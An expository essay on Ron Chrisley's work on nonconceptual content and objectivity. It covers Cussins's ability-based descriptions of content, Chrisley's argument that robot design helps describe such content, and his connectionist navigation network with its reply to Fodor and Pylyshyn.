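# Ron Chrisley on nonconceptual content, embodiment and robotics

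## What are nonconceptual content and objectivity, and where did Chrisley's questions come from?

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a mental state is how that state presents the world as being. The belief that it is raining, for example, has the content that it is raining. Nonconceptual content is content that a creature's state can have even if the creature lacks the concepts needed to put it into words. In the 1990s, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley asked how a theorist could describe nonconceptual content, and how a creature might move from having such content to representing a world that exists independently of the creature. He thought that robots and neural networks could help answer both questions.

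Chrisley's background is in engineering as well as philosophy. According to a short biography, Applied Machine Learning Days' *Ron Chrisley*, he researched speech recognition in Finland and Japan, lectured in philosophy at Sussex from 1992 and received a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford in 1997. The University of Sussex lists him as Professor of Cognitive Science and AI.

Chrisley's work on the subject begins with "Cognitive Map Construction and Use" (1990), a summer-school paper on a neural network for navigation. A longer article, "Connectionism, Cognitive Maps and the Development of Objectivity", followed in 1993. Andy Holland criticised that article in a 1994 master's thesis at Sussex, and that November he and Chrisley answered the criticisms in a joint report, *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* (1994). They published a version in the proceedings of a Swedish conference on connectionism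 (Chrisley and Holland 1995). Chrisley makes the philosophical case for robots in a book chapter, *Taking Embodiment Seriously*. PhilPapers dates it to 1994, but a library record gives 1995 as the copyright year of the book, *Android Epistemology*, so 1995 is the better date.

### Conceptual and nonconceptual content

Nonconceptual content is easiest to understand by contrast with conceptual content, and belief is the standard case of a state with conceptual content. Suppose someone believes that her car is parked in the driveway. A physicist could accurately describe the state of affairs that makes this belief true in terms of particles, but this would be a bad description of what she believes, because she does not think of her car in that way and may know no physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), which uses this example, calls the rule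 behind it the conceptual constraint: a description of what someone believes or says should use only concepts that the person has.

Two ideas support the rule. The first is that a description of someone's belief should be faithful to how she takes the world to be. The second is that how she takes the world to be depends on which concepts she has. Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the first idea but deny that her concepts fully determine how she takes the world to be.

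Gareth Evans held in *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, that the senses, including the sense of one's own body, supply information whose content does not depend on the perceiver's concepts. The perceiver applies concepts afterwards, when she uses this information in thinking and reasoning and judges that something is so. For example, someone who sees a dozen shades of green on a hillside may have no concept for most of them, and her judgement that the hill is green leaves out much of what she saw. Christopher Peacocke later built an argument on this point, that experience is more finely grained than the perceiver's concepts.

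Evans was not always clear about whether he meant experience or some process underlying it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he seems to have thought that perceptual information becomes conscious only when the perceiver applies concepts to it. Much of the later debate is about conscious experience instead.

He was clearer about what having a concept involves. His Generality Constraint concerns thoughts that ascribe a property to a thing. If someone can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly, she must also have the concepts she needs to think that John is friendly or that Harry is happy. On this view, thinking that John is happy uses two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of John, which she could also use in thinking that he is tall. The other is knowing what it is for a person to be happy, which isn't specific to John. The constraint concerns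 only what she is able to think, so she need not believe that Harry is happy or ever have wondered about it.

The philosopher Adrian Cussins, on whom Chrisley drew heavily, traces this strong condition to logic. In *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (Cussins, 1992), he explains that the standard account of words like "everyone" and "someone" already assumes it. To understand "everyone is happy", a person must know what it would be for anyone to be happy, including people she has never met and could not name. Her grasp of happiness therefore cannot depend on her knowing John. Perception seems to work differently. When an animal sees a mug, its sense of which thing is there may be inseparable from its sense of how the thing looks and what it can do with it.

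The perceivers Evans described had concepts as well as senses, which left open whether a creature with no concepts at all could have states with content. Peacocke argued in 1992 that it could not. José Luis Bermúdez replied in 1994 that it could, and that psychologists need such states to explain what animals and infants do. By 2002 Peacocke had changed his mind. Chrisley's project is closer to Bermúdez's view, because Chrisley wanted to describe the states a creature has before it fully grasps its surroundings as a world independent of itself.

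### Objective and pre-objective representation

Lacking concepts is different from failing to represent the world as independent, though Cussins and Chrisley connect the two closely. For Chrisley and Holland, a way of representing something is objective if, for example, it presents that thing as able to exist while nobody perceives it. Pre-objective representation still represents the world, but not as independent of whoever represents it. Objectivity in this sense is unrelated to fair-mindedness, and it comes in degrees.

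A baby follows a rattle with her eyes and reaches for it. When someone drops a cloth over the rattle, she stops reaching and looks elsewhere. She can be described as representing something about the world well enough to guide her hand, but not representing an object that continues to exist under the cloth. An older child lifts the cloth. This example is simplified, since even very young infants seem to keep track of hidden objects under some conditions. They become more reliable at it over the first months, which fits the idea that objectivity comes in degrees. Chrisley was more interested in places than in objects, and in 1993 he wrote of "place permanence", by analogy with the object permanence that psychologists study in infants.

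Cussins also connects objectivity with the possibility of error. If a creature represents a thing as public, as something that others could in principle pick out from other points of view, then the creature can be wrong about it, and so can also be right. Without that separation between the creature and the thing, the notion of truth does not apply. He draws on P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1959 that anyone who distinguishes themselves from the things they hear already allows that those things could go on existing unheard.

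### The coffee mug and the two realms

Cussins's proposal starts from the problem of how a theorist should say what an animal's perception contains when, for example, it sees a coffee mug on a table. Many descriptions of the content would be accurate, but Cussins wants the one that reveals what matters for the theory, which he calls canonical. For example, gold is both the yellow, shiny stuff in the river-bed and the substance with atomic number 79, but only the second description is much use to a physicist.

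The usual way to specify the content of a perception is to describe the world as the perception presents it. For example, the content might be that there is a half-full mug on the table. Cussins uses the term "realm of reference" for the things and facts that make a content correct or incorrect.

The theorist could also mention that the animal can follow the mug as it moves, take hold of it, and respond when it changes. Its eyes, muscles and nerves make this possible, and they pick up and store information about the mug's weight, colour and position. These abilities and mechanisms, by which the animal grasps the content, make up the realm of embodiment. Cussins credits Evans with seeing that a theorist can say what a content is by describing the animal's abilities instead of the mug.

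The animal has its abilities as know-how and need not be thinking about them. Cussins compares this to knowing how to raise his left hand to a point several inches above his right ear. He can do it at once, and he knows that he can, without consulting a description of the movement. On his view, one sees the mug in a similar way, as something to grasp, drink from or push over. Theorists need long, ugly, heavily hyphenated phrases to describe such content because they are putting into language something that the perceiver has in another form.

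All this can look like a plain mistake. If the theorist describes the content by the animal's abilities, does the content not become true or false according to how good the animal is at reaching and tracking? That would be absurd. Either there is a mug on the table or there is not, whatever the condition of the animal's eyes, and whether or not any animal is looking. Cussins agrees that it would be absurd. His reply is that the objection needs a premise which he rejects:

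1. The theorist describes a content by referring to a creature's abilities.
2. To describe a content is to state what would make it true.
3. So the creature's abilities are part of what makes the content true.

The conclusion does not follow without the middle step. The mug and the table determine whether the perception is correct, while the creature's abilities determine its cognitive significance, which is roughly how the mug is presented to the creature. Cussins can therefore remain a realist about mugs. He is also not proposing that a content is true when the creature is in a position to verify it, since that would still be a theory of what makes contents true.

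I think the reply works against the charge of confusion, but it leaves a debt.

If the description never mentions the mug, we still need to know why those abilities amount to a perception of the mug. Cussins holds that describing a content by abilities can indirectly fix what it is about, but he concedes that someone still has to show how.

### Building concepts out of abilities

Cussins thinks that a creature with only these abilities does not perceive an object. It is aware only of how to move in response to changes close by. If its perception had an object, that object would exist only for this one creature, and only while something like its present contact with the mug lasted. Cussins concludes that this would not be an object, so the creature's content is pre-objective.

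Evans dealt with the gap by adding a separate layer of conceptual thought, in which perceivers turn perceptual information into judgements about objects by applying basic conceptual skills to it. Cussins found this unsatisfying because it leaves nonconceptual content dependent on an existing conceptual system. He wanted to explain concepts in terms of nonconceptual content, an approach he called "constructionist". He argued that the tradition that runs from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, starts with mind and world already separate, and so cannot explain how a creature comes to have a world set apart from itself. A theory that did explain this could also help explain how children acquire their first concepts and how thought evolved.

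The obvious worry is that every content must be true or false, which would leave the theory nothing to build with. A content presents the world as being some way, and it is true if the world is that way and false if not. Cussins turns to sentences such as "it is raining", which Strawson called feature-placing. They report rain without picking out a particular thing and ascribing a property to it. The example makes it easier to believe that representation could do without the structure of "John is happy", but the worry remains, since "it is raining" can be false. Cussins claimed only to show that a theory of this kind is possible, and said that he was not arguing for its adoption.

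His interest in neural networks came from the same search for something more basic than concepts. A connectionist network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the weights of the connections. Classical AI programs, by contrast, manipulate symbols according to rules. Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, objected that classical cognitive science had borrowed its theory of representation from logic, and so could explain psychological phenomena only through relations among concepts, or between concepts and a creature's sensors and muscles. A program given symbols for John, Harry, happiness and friendliness, and rules for combining them, can form all four thoughts in Evans's example straight away. This is convenient for a programmer, but it doesn't help explain how a creature without this ability might acquire it.

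Cussins thought such explanations did not suit connectionism as Paul Smolensky had presented it. In Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), a network produces behaviour by satisfying many soft constraints at once rather than interpreting hard rules. Its designer need not start by assigning a symbol to each thing the network will represent. Cussins could then describe the creature's experience in terms of abilities and the machinery underneath in terms of a network, and the two accounts would fit together.

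Chrisley and Holland adopted this preference for networks, and their system shows part of its appeal. The patterns of activity in a network can be more or less alike in their effects, and they change as the network learns. A theorist can therefore look for stages between a pattern that is useful only in one situation and one that stands for the same thing in every situation. Ready-made symbols may have no such stages. This is a good reason to study development in networks, though a given network may not develop in the right direction.

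Cussins also supplied the test case, finding one's way around. A newcomer to a town may know only that she turns left at the bakery and then right at the church, which works only if she starts from her front door. After some months she can reach the church from anywhere, even by streets she has never taken. Her grasp of where the church is no longer depends on how she got there. Chrisley and Holland treat such progress as a model case of the move from perspective-dependent to more objective representation, and Chrisley built his navigation network to study it. In the chapter on robots, he took up the other problem, which was what a theorist should use in place of all those hyphens.

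## Why did Chrisley think that robots are needed to describe nonconceptual content?

Cussins's hyphenated phrases are hard to check. Two theorists could write different strings of words for the same animal and have no obvious way to settle who was right. In *Taking embodiment seriously*, Chrisley argued that theorists should look for help to the people who design robots. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

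1. To explain what a creature does by the content of its states, a theorist must be able to say what that content is.
2. Theorists usually say it with a "that"-clause, as in "she believes that the cup is full".
3. A "that"-clause will not work for nonconceptual content, because it brings in concepts that the creature may lack.
4. So theorists need some other way to describe such content.
5. Contents are aspects of systems that have bodies and act in an environment, and a description can make use of this.
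6. People who design robots learn how such systems work in real time and real space.
7. So descriptions of nonconceptual content should draw on what robot designers have learned.

Chrisley's abstract includes the conclusion, the claim that "that"-clauses fail, and the point about embodiment. Steps 1 and 6, and the reason in step 3, are additions that those claims seem to need.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because defenders of nonconceptual content have already given up the rule that a description may use only the creature's own concepts. They can say that a baby sees that the cup is full, and add that she has no concept of a cup. If "that"-clauses fail, it must be because they misrepresent how the creature takes the world to be, for example by making its grasp of things look richer or more orderly than it is.

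### A robot and a wall

An invented example is a small robot that moves at 20 centimetres a second, with a distance sensor on each side of its front. From the sensor readings and the speed of its wheels, it works out how soon it would hit something. It turns towards the side with more room, and turns more sharply the less time it has. It keeps no record of earlier readings. A wall is now 30 centimetres in front of it, slightly nearer on the right.

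Suppose a theorist writes that the robot represents that there is a wall 30 centimetres ahead. The description of the wall is accurate, but the robot would respond in the same way to a cardboard box or a person's leg, so nothing about the robot justifies the word "wall". "There is a wall" also describes something that stays where it is when the robot leaves, but once the robot has turned away, none of its states is about the wall.

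Even "there is an obstacle ahead" attributes too much to the robot. Anyone who understands that sentence can also understand that there is an obstacle behind them, or in the next room, and the robot can't represent either. "Something is there" attributes less, but it no longer explains why the robot turns left, or why so gently.

The theorist can also describe the same state by what the robot can do. If the robot needs 10 centimetres of clearance to turn, it can travel another 20 centimetres before it must start turning. That takes one second, and its motors take 0.2 seconds to respond, so it has 0.8 seconds to send the signal. The theorist can say that the state presents the surroundings as to-be-turned-from-within-0.8-seconds, with more room on the left. At 40 centimetres a second, the robot would have only 0.3 seconds. The description by abilities changes with the speed, as does the robot's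 behaviour, but the "that"-clause about the wall stays the same.

Knowing the robot's design also lets the theorist test a description of its content, rather than just argue about how to hyphenate it. If an engineer disconnected the speed signal, the robot would treat the two cases alike, and the theorist would have to withdraw the distinction between them.

The new description also uses concepts the robot lacks, such as those of a second and a motor. But a "that"-clause is supposed to express the content, so that anyone who understands the clause thereby grasps how things are for the creature. The description by abilities only refers to the content, by describing what the robot can do, and nobody needs to suppose that the robot could think in those terms.

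### Content, or only its causes?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers but deny that they describe any content. An engineer can explain why the robot turns by citing the sensor readings and motor delays that cause the turn. It isn't clear what anyone adds to that explanation by saying that the world is presented to the robot in some way.

Cussins has a partial answer. He does not identify nonconceptual content with abilities, just as nobody identifies the content of a belief about a mug with the mug. A theorist can refer to the mug in describing the belief because the mug is available to the believer in experience. Similarly, a theorist can refer to abilities in describing nonconceptual content because the perceiver knows, through experience, how to use them. This is plausible for a person reaching for a mug, but it helps little with the robot, which has the abilities but which we have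 no reason to think experiences anything. The robot may have no content, but studying it could still help us learn to describe creatures that do. Chrisley's conclusion allows for this, since it is about using the concepts and insights of robot design.

Another way to approach the sceptic is to ask what attributing content is good for. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, answers that we need it for psychological explanation. For example, Bob ran across the room because he believed that his stuffed dinosaur was on the other side. Explanations like this require us not only to tell beliefs apart, which we could do by numbering them, but also to capture how beliefs bear on one another. Someone who believes two things tends to believe their conjunction, at least when the question comes up, but if we only numbered beliefs, nothing about belief 7 and belief 12 would suggest that belief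 40 should follow. Heck compares this with temperature, which we measure with real numbers because their natural order matches the order from colder to hotter.

By this standard, the description of the robot does fairly well. Less time means a sharper turn, so the order of the times matches the order of the responses. An inventory of the robot's parts would not show this. But the engineer's equations contain the same ordering, so this need not convince the sceptic. The case for content would be stronger if the same state guided many different actions, and if the robot could be mistaken and correct itself.

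### A kind of content or a kind of state?

Step 3 also assumes that a state which requires no concepts has a different kind of content from a belief. But as Heck pointed out in 2000, whether a state requires concepts and what kind of content it has are separate questions. According to the "state view", someone can see a surface as being a particular shade even if she has no concept of that shade. This view is only about what it takes to be in a state. According to the "content view", perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The fact that we see more shades than we have concepts for supports the state view, but does not by itself establish the content view.

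This matters for Chrisley because, if only the state view is true, a baby's perception could have exactly the content that a "that"-clause gives, even though she lacks the concepts. Describing that content in terms of abilities might still be useful, but the argument would give no reason to think it necessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Bermúdez asked in 2007 why beliefs should require concepts when perceptions don't, if both have the same kind of content. A defender of the state view might say that beliefs and perceptions play different roles in the mind. But that doesn't explain why only one of these roles depends on concepts, and a difference in content is the natural explanation.

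Toribio replied more directly in 2008, arguing that a description of content should be faithful to how the creature takes the world to be, which depends on its cognitive capacities. So if a creature has no conceptual capacities, a theorist should not attribute conceptual content to it. Duhau answered arguments of this sort in 2014, though the encyclopedia concludes that the distinction probably collapses.

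Toribio's argument is the one Chrisley needs, because it goes from what a creature can do to how a theorist should describe its states. It will not persuade people who reject the demand for faithfulness. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, treats the content of every state, including belief, as a set of possible worlds, roughly the ways things could be that would make the state correct. He does so even though few believers know anything about possible worlds. On his account all content is nonconceptual, and perception needs no special treatment.

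Heck argues for the content view in a different way, starting from the structure of the states. Heck counts the content of belief as conceptual because believing draws on the separable abilities that Evans described. A mental map of Boston, however, places landmarks relative to one another but does not divide into sentences in any particular way. No map is the negation of another. If someone finds that a landmark is not where she thought, and moves it on her map, its relations to many other landmarks change at once.

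If we wrote out all the relations on the map in one enormous "that"-clause, we would have to choose how to order the clauses and where to divide them, and nothing in the map would correspond to our choices. Heck concludes that the content of the map is something geometrical, a "spatial distribution".

This is a better reason to distrust "that"-clauses than the one in step 3. It applies even to people who have every concept in the clause, because the structure of the sentence explains nothing about the state. It also sensibly requires anyone who claims that a creature's content is nonconceptual to examine how its states are related to each other and what they do, not just which words it lacks.

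### Would something other than robots do?

A theorist can describe a spatial distribution using geometry, without a robot. Christopher Peacocke had already worked out a detailed proposal of this kind by 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorist takes each point around the perceiver that the perceiver can tell apart from its neighbours, and specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity and colour. The content consists of all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that fit this specification, and the perception is correct if the space is filled in one of those ways.

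So even if "that"-clauses fail, step 5 is only one way to go on. Peacocke's account includes the body, since directions and distances are measured from it, but leaves out the body's abilities. Chrisley would have to show that these abilities add something. The example of the robot and the wall suggests that time is one thing they add, because a scene with a wall 30 centimetres away is the same whichever of the two speeds the robot moves at. Peacocke has already had to extend his account once. A square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, though the surfaces are in the same places, so he added a second layer of nonconceptual content, which includes the symmetries that the perceiver notices. Someone who likes his approach could perhaps add a layer for action too, and it is hard to say in advance whether the result would be a rival to Chrisley's proposal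 or a version of it.

Another alternative is to study animals or infants directly. They have bodies and act in real time, and unlike the wall-avoiding robot, they are creatures to which psychologists already attribute perceptions. However, their behaviour often fits more than one description. In a well-known experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants got used to watching a screen swing through 180 degrees. Their interest revived when the screen seemed to pass through an object behind it. Elizabeth Spelke takes such results as evidence that infants have an early concept of an object. Philosophers who think that having a concept involves being able to justify one's judgements would describe the same infants as having nonconceptual content. More experiments of the same kind may not settle this, since the disagreement is partly about what a concept is.

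Robots would not settle that part either. Their advantage is that a designer can open them up, change one thing and watch what happens, as with the speed signal. The designer can also know exactly what information is available to each part. This is easiest with simple robots, which are also the least likely to have content. If a robot learns its own way of doing things, the designer may have to study it much as a biologist studies an animal.

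So it seems too strong to say that nobody could describe nonconceptual content without robots. A biologist could measure how soon a fly must turn to avoid a window and reach a description much like the one above. But she would be using ideas such as delay and feedback, which engineers developed for machines. Chrisley's claim is more convincing if we take it to mean that we need a way of thinking about bodies in action, and that working with robots is one of the best ways to learn it.

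### Embodied AI and the exchange with Anderson

Chrisley returned to these questions in a 2003 commentary on Michael Anderson's survey of embodied cognition, the approach that explains intelligence partly through the body and its interactions with the world. In his reply, *Representations, symbols, and embodiment* (2003), Anderson singled out two of Chrisley's suggestions. The first was that embodied AI not only guides the building of intelligent systems but also supplies concepts that help us understand the systems we already build. This is close to the conclusion of the 1990s chapter, and Anderson thought it "just right". The second was that if intelligence really depends on interaction, we may have to interact with such systems to understand and evaluate them. Anderson found this intriguing and hoped that Chrisley would explain it in more detail.

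Chrisley and Anderson disagreed about how action is connected with meaning. Anderson had written that a commoner who sits on the king's throne must have misunderstood what a throne is, or what a chair is. Chrisley objected that this seems to make appropriate behaviour a condition of thinking about a thing at all. In that case nobody could be wrong about anything, because a person who acted inappropriately towards a throne would not be thinking about it.

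Any attempt to describe content in terms of abilities risks the same problem. If our robot drives into a glass door, we want to say that it misrepresented the door. But if representing something means coping with it, the robot did not represent the door at all, and so did not misrepresent it.

Anderson replied that he held no such view. He thinks a state represents a thing by guiding action towards it, whether or not the action is appropriate. A child who has learned that a vase is breakable may handle it gently, or may smash it because that would be fun. Error shows up when an action fails. This is a reasonable answer, and a defender of ability-based content could adopt it. But it still requires some way to say which thing a failed action was directed at, which is the hard part in the case of the glass door.

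Chrisley also complained that Anderson had made too much of "grounding", the question of how symbols get their meaning from the world. He thought this emphasized representational content, as if embodied AI agreed with classical AI about what mattered most. This is a little surprising, because Chrisley had wanted robots to help describe content. Anderson answered that he had meant something much broader than the grounding of symbols. But he also expected symbols to be a necessary part of explaining human intelligence, closely tied to older systems for sensing and moving.

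### Depicting what words cannot specify

Chrisley gave robots a more direct role in the 2007 paper *Synthetic Phenomenology*, written with Parthemore. The paper starts from the same difficulty as the earlier chapter. Explaining a particular experience requires specifying its content, and words can't specify all of it. For visual experience, Chrisley and Parthemore propose using depictions. A depiction can evoke the content by producing a similar experience in the viewer, or refer to the content without reproducing it. They argue that, for practical reasons, it is best to generate the depictions with a physical or simulated robot that perceives and acts.

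Chrisley and Parthemore call their method "synthetic phenomenology", where "phenomenology" means the description of experience. They distinguish it from "synthetic phenomenality", their term for attempts to create, simulate or model conscious states in a machine. Their method aims to specify the experience of a hypothetical organism that the robot models.

This is why the robot need not be conscious. If the depiction works by evoking an experience, the experience occurs in the person who looks at it. Similarly, a crash-test dummy helps engineers find out what would injure a passenger, even though the dummy feels nothing. The dummy has to resemble a passenger in relevant respects, such as its weight and how its joints bend, and the robot has to resemble the organism in how it senses and moves. The method could go wrong, however, because it is much less clear how to check a depiction against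 the experience of a hypothetical organism than how to check a dummy against real injuries.

In the 1990s chapter the robot was a source of concepts, but here it is an instrument that produces the description. Pictures avoid the structure of sentences, and they can show a precise shade without naming it. But Peacocke's square is a problem for pictures too. Two people can look at the same picture and see a tilted square or an upright diamond, so the picture alone does not specify which experience the organism has. Similarly, a single picture of the wall does not show how long the robot has to turn. For that we would still need to know what the robot can do, and Chrisley and Parthemore do say that their method should use an agent's interactions and capacities as well as its states.

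## How does Chrisley's navigation network work, and what was it meant to show?

Chrisley urged philosophers to learn from robot designers, and he also built a system himself, which he ran as a simulation rather than in a physical robot. He introduced it in the 1990 summer-school paper and put it to philosophical use in the 1993 article. That article is number 259 in *Cognitive science research papers*, the Centre for Cognitive Science's list of reports from Sussex, and a version of the chapter on robots is number 246, so he was probably working on both at about the same time.

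### Synthetic epistemology

Chrisley and Holland call the method synthetic epistemology, which means building and analysing artificial systems to clarify philosophical questions about how agents represent the world. They compare it to the study of flight. Someone who wants to understand aerodynamics may learn more from a simple glider than from the feathers and muscles of a sparrow, because she can control the glider's design and analyse it more easily. Similarly, a theorist can try out a new idea about representation on a simple artificial agent before applying it to animals or people.

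They also quote Christopher Langton, who helped found the field of artificial life. He argued that artificial systems with lifelike behaviour are worth studying even if nature never used the same processes, because they help biologists see life on earth as one case among many possible ones. By the same reasoning, studying a network that represents places as no animal does could still help us understand what it takes to represent a place.

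Anybody can see whether a glider stays in the air, but Chrisley needed a way to tell whether a network represented its world more objectively than before, because nobody can see that just by looking at the network.

Navigation is useful here because an agent with a better grasp of a place can work out more about it. The newcomer looking for the church, for instance, cannot at first say where an untried turning would take her. So a theorist can examine an agent's grasp of a place by looking at what it predicts about paths it has never taken.

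### How the network makes a prediction

Chrisley's network, the Connectionist Navigational Map (CNM), predicts what an agent would sense after a given move. The agent's current sensations are not enough for this, because different places can produce the same sensations. In the simulated world that Chrisley and Holland used, for example, two cells both gave the sensation 1001, but moving north led to 1111 from one and 0100 from the other. The network therefore also needs a representation of where the agent is, called the location code, which is a pattern of activity across five units.

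The network has two parts. The T mapping (for "topological") takes a location code and a move, and produces a new location code. The D mapping (for "descriptive") takes a location code and produces a predicted sensation. Since the output of T can go back in as its next input, the agent can work through a series of moves without making any of them. If *a* is the code for the agent's present location, then the network's prediction for going north and then east is:

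D(T(T(*a*, north), east))

The calculation starts with the innermost term, T(*a*, north), which is the code for the cell to the north. T then combines that code with the move east to give a code for the next cell, and D turns this code into a sensation. In the same simulated world, an agent that makes these two moves from a certain cell marked 0010 passes through a cell marked 1100 and ends in one marked 0100. A trained network should therefore produce 0100, and it can do so without calculating the 1100 on the way.

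T has nine input units, five for the location code and four for the move. These feed six hidden units, which feed the five units that carry the new location code. D connects those five units directly to four output units, one for each bit of the sensation. The whole network has 104 connections, which made it small even for the time.

The agent's world is a 9 by 9 grid of cells. Each cell has a fixed four-bit sensation. Only 16 sensations are possible, so about five cells share each one on average. The agent always faces north and can move to any of the eight adjacent cells. The four move units stand for north, south, east and west, and a diagonal move switches on two of them.

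Chrisley and Holland admit that this world is deliberately impoverished, but they point out that it is richer than the artificial grammars that other researchers had trained similar networks to learn. The states of those grammars had no sensory properties, whereas a cell in the grid gives the agent a sensation, though other cells may give the same one. They think this begins to justify calling what the CNM learns spatial.

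### Learning a route from memory

The agent starts by making a journey that begins and ends at a cell called home. How it finds its way back is left open. It remembers each move and the sensation that followed, and then learns by going over the journey in memory:

1. It gives home an arbitrary location code.
2. It stores that code and the first move, together with the sensation that followed on the real journey.
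3. It feeds the code and the move through T to get a new location code.
4. It stores the new code with the next move and the next remembered sensation, and continues in this way to the end of the route.
5. It trains on the stored list, using the standard method of backpropagation to adjust the connection weights so that predicted sensations come closer to remembered ones.
6. After six passes through the list, it makes a new list with the changed weights and trains again.

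The agent has to keep making new lists because, once the weights change, T produces a slightly different code for the same home and first move, and the old entries no longer match what the network produces. In the 1994 experiments, training took 16,330 passes on average for routes of about thirty moves, so the agent made roughly 2,700 lists per route.

The procedure doesn't specify what the location codes should be. The only targets are the remembered sensations, and the network has no information that, say, the fourth and nineteenth moves led to the same cell. If a code comes to stand for a place, it must be because this helps the network predict sensations.

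The structure of space does not change during a creature's lifetime, so the creature could be born with a way of representing space instead of learning one. Chrisley and Holland accept that this is possible, but reply that we would then need to explain how the ability developed in the species. They add that even a creature with an inborn system might do better if it could adjust it.

### Why the network does not receive current sensations

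Chrisley and Holland deliberately gave the CNM no input for what the agent is sensing now, so the network has only its own location codes to work from. With such an input, it might have worked using only rules of thumb about which sensations tend to follow which.

David Rumelhart, who had helped popularise backpropagation, objected that this is unlike human and animal navigation, since animals mostly find out what comes next by looking to see where they are. Chrisley and Holland agree that much of what animals do requires nothing as abstract as a map, and perhaps no representation at all. They describe a practical joke to show that people sometimes need more than sensations.

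A speaker at a conference in Skövde, Sweden, leaves the lecture theatre for a few minutes. While he is out, the others redecorate it to look almost exactly like a lecture theatre he knows in Brighton, and hide. When he returns, he will wonder why the room suddenly looks like the one in Brighton, but he will not believe that he has travelled there.

If he avoided being fooled by relying on tiny differences, such as the age of the paint, he would also have trouble recognising the original room after a coffee break in which somebody had moved the overhead projector. Chrisley and Holland mention a man known as S., whose memory for detail was so exact that he found it hard to recognise a face when its expression changed. Most people can recognise a place by how it relates to other places, even when it looks quite different.

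The story shows that recognising a place takes more than matching sensations, but the speaker is rather unlike the CNM. He is puzzled because what he sees conflicts with what he knows about where he has been, whereas the CNM has nothing to compare with its record of moves. If someone picked up the agent and put it down three cells away, its location code would stay the same and its predictions would be for the wrong place. Chrisley and Holland say the network illustrates principles that apply when local sensory information is not enough. They do not offer it as a model of how any animal navigates.

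### Using one code for one place

The CNM typically produces a different location code after every move, even when the agent returns to a cell. Each code is tied to one journey, so it is closer to "where I am after the fifth move" than to a name for the cell. Chrisley wanted to know whether the codes could come to stand for the cell itself, however the agent had reached it.

Chrisley and Holland define this more exactly. A system represents a place systematically if it has a representation that meets two conditions:

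1. Whenever the system uses that representation, it uses it for that place and not for any other.
2. Whenever the system needs to represent that place, it can use that representation.

For the CNM, this means that a location code is normally active if, and only if, the agent is at that place. Both conditions are necessary. If the network used the same code for every cell, that code would be active at the right place but also everywhere else. If it used a fresh code for every visit, each code would be active only at its own place, but not each time the agent returned there.

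Two patterns of activity in a network are rarely identical, so the definition treats codes as the same if they are functionally very similar, meaning they lead to nearly the same predictions. Systematicity is therefore a matter of degree. It is greater when more of the routes to a place produce equivalent codes, and smaller when other places produce those codes too. Chrisley and Holland doubt that the CNM could ever be perfectly systematic, because a slight difference between two codes will probably grow as T processes further moves. They are also unsure whether people could be perfectly systematic without external symbols.

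They use systematicity to measure how objective a set of representations is, which is a substantial assumption. A code that does not depend on the agent's route is less tied to one perspective, but an objective representation was also supposed to present a place as something that could exist unperceived. It isn't obvious that a route-independent code does this.

### The claim of 1993

In the 1993 article, Chrisley reported that the CNM could develop systematic codes, at least where a route crossed itself. For example, the agent might enter a cell from the south and leave to the north, then later on the same route enter it from the west and leave to the east. At first the network has different codes, *x* and *y*, for the two visits. In training, it learns what follows from *x* and a move north and from *y* and a move east, but it never encounters *x* with a move east.

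Chrisley found that in many such cases the two codes became functionally equivalent. The network could then apply what it had learned about *y* to *x*, and so correctly predict what the agent would sense if the agent came in from the south and turned east, a path it had never taken. A simple list of remembered moves and sensations could not make this prediction, because its entry for the first visit records only the move north. Chrisley therefore had some reason to say that the network was doing more than memorising its route.

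The achievement is modest because the agent had already made each of these moves, and only their combination was new. Chrisley and Holland describe a harder test, in which an agent has gone from one cell to the cell below it only by moving east, south and then west. The agent has enough information to predict the result of a single move south, but it has never made that move.

To explain why codes converge, Chrisley first contrasts networks with symbolic programs. In a symbolic program, what a programmer attaches to one symbol doesn't restrict what she can attach to another. In the CNM, every code passes through the same connections, so D can hardly turn two very similar codes into different sensations, and training tends to make codes similar if they have to produce the same sensation. Two visits to the same cell always require the same sensation, which pushes their codes together. Visits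 to different cells that happen to feel the same have the same effect, and Holland began his criticism with this point in 1994.

### The reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn

Chrisley also meant the 1993 article as a defence of connectionism. Networks had done well at some tasks, but critics doubted that this could amount to a theory of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* lists face recognition, reading and the detection of simple grammatical structure among the skills networks have learned.

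Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the best-known version of the criticism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think a given thought can also think others related to it in content. For example, someone who can think that the dog is chasing the cat can also think that the cat is chasing the dog. On classical theories, this is because thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and a thinker who has the parts can rearrange them. A network without structured symbols might have one of these abilities and lack the other. An engineer could build a network with structured symbols, but on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view it would only be the machinery on which a classical system runs.

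Chrisley replied that connectionist networks and nonconceptual content suit each other. The requirement that thoughts can be rearranged is close to Evans's Generality Constraint, which applies to conceptual thought. If some states have content without satisfying that constraint, a theory of the mind needs something to carry that content, and a system that guaranteed full generality from the start would be a poor choice. The networks' lack of such a guarantee, which looks like a defect, is therefore an advantage for this purpose. Chrisley thought the idea of nonconceptual content benefits too, because anyone who wants to explain the mind as part of nature has to say what sort of state could carry such content.

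This reply will not persuade someone who denies that there is any such content. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that cognitive capacities always show these symmetries, which leaves no room for a large class of exceptions. The reply also does little to show that networks can explain adult thought, where the symmetries are hardest to deny. If a network did develop the ability to rearrange its thoughts freely, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it now implemented a classical system. Chrisley could accept that and still object that the classical theory describes only the end of the process. It therefore matters to the dispute whether the CNM's codes really develop as he said, because they would then be a small example of a network acquiring some generality that nobody had built into it.

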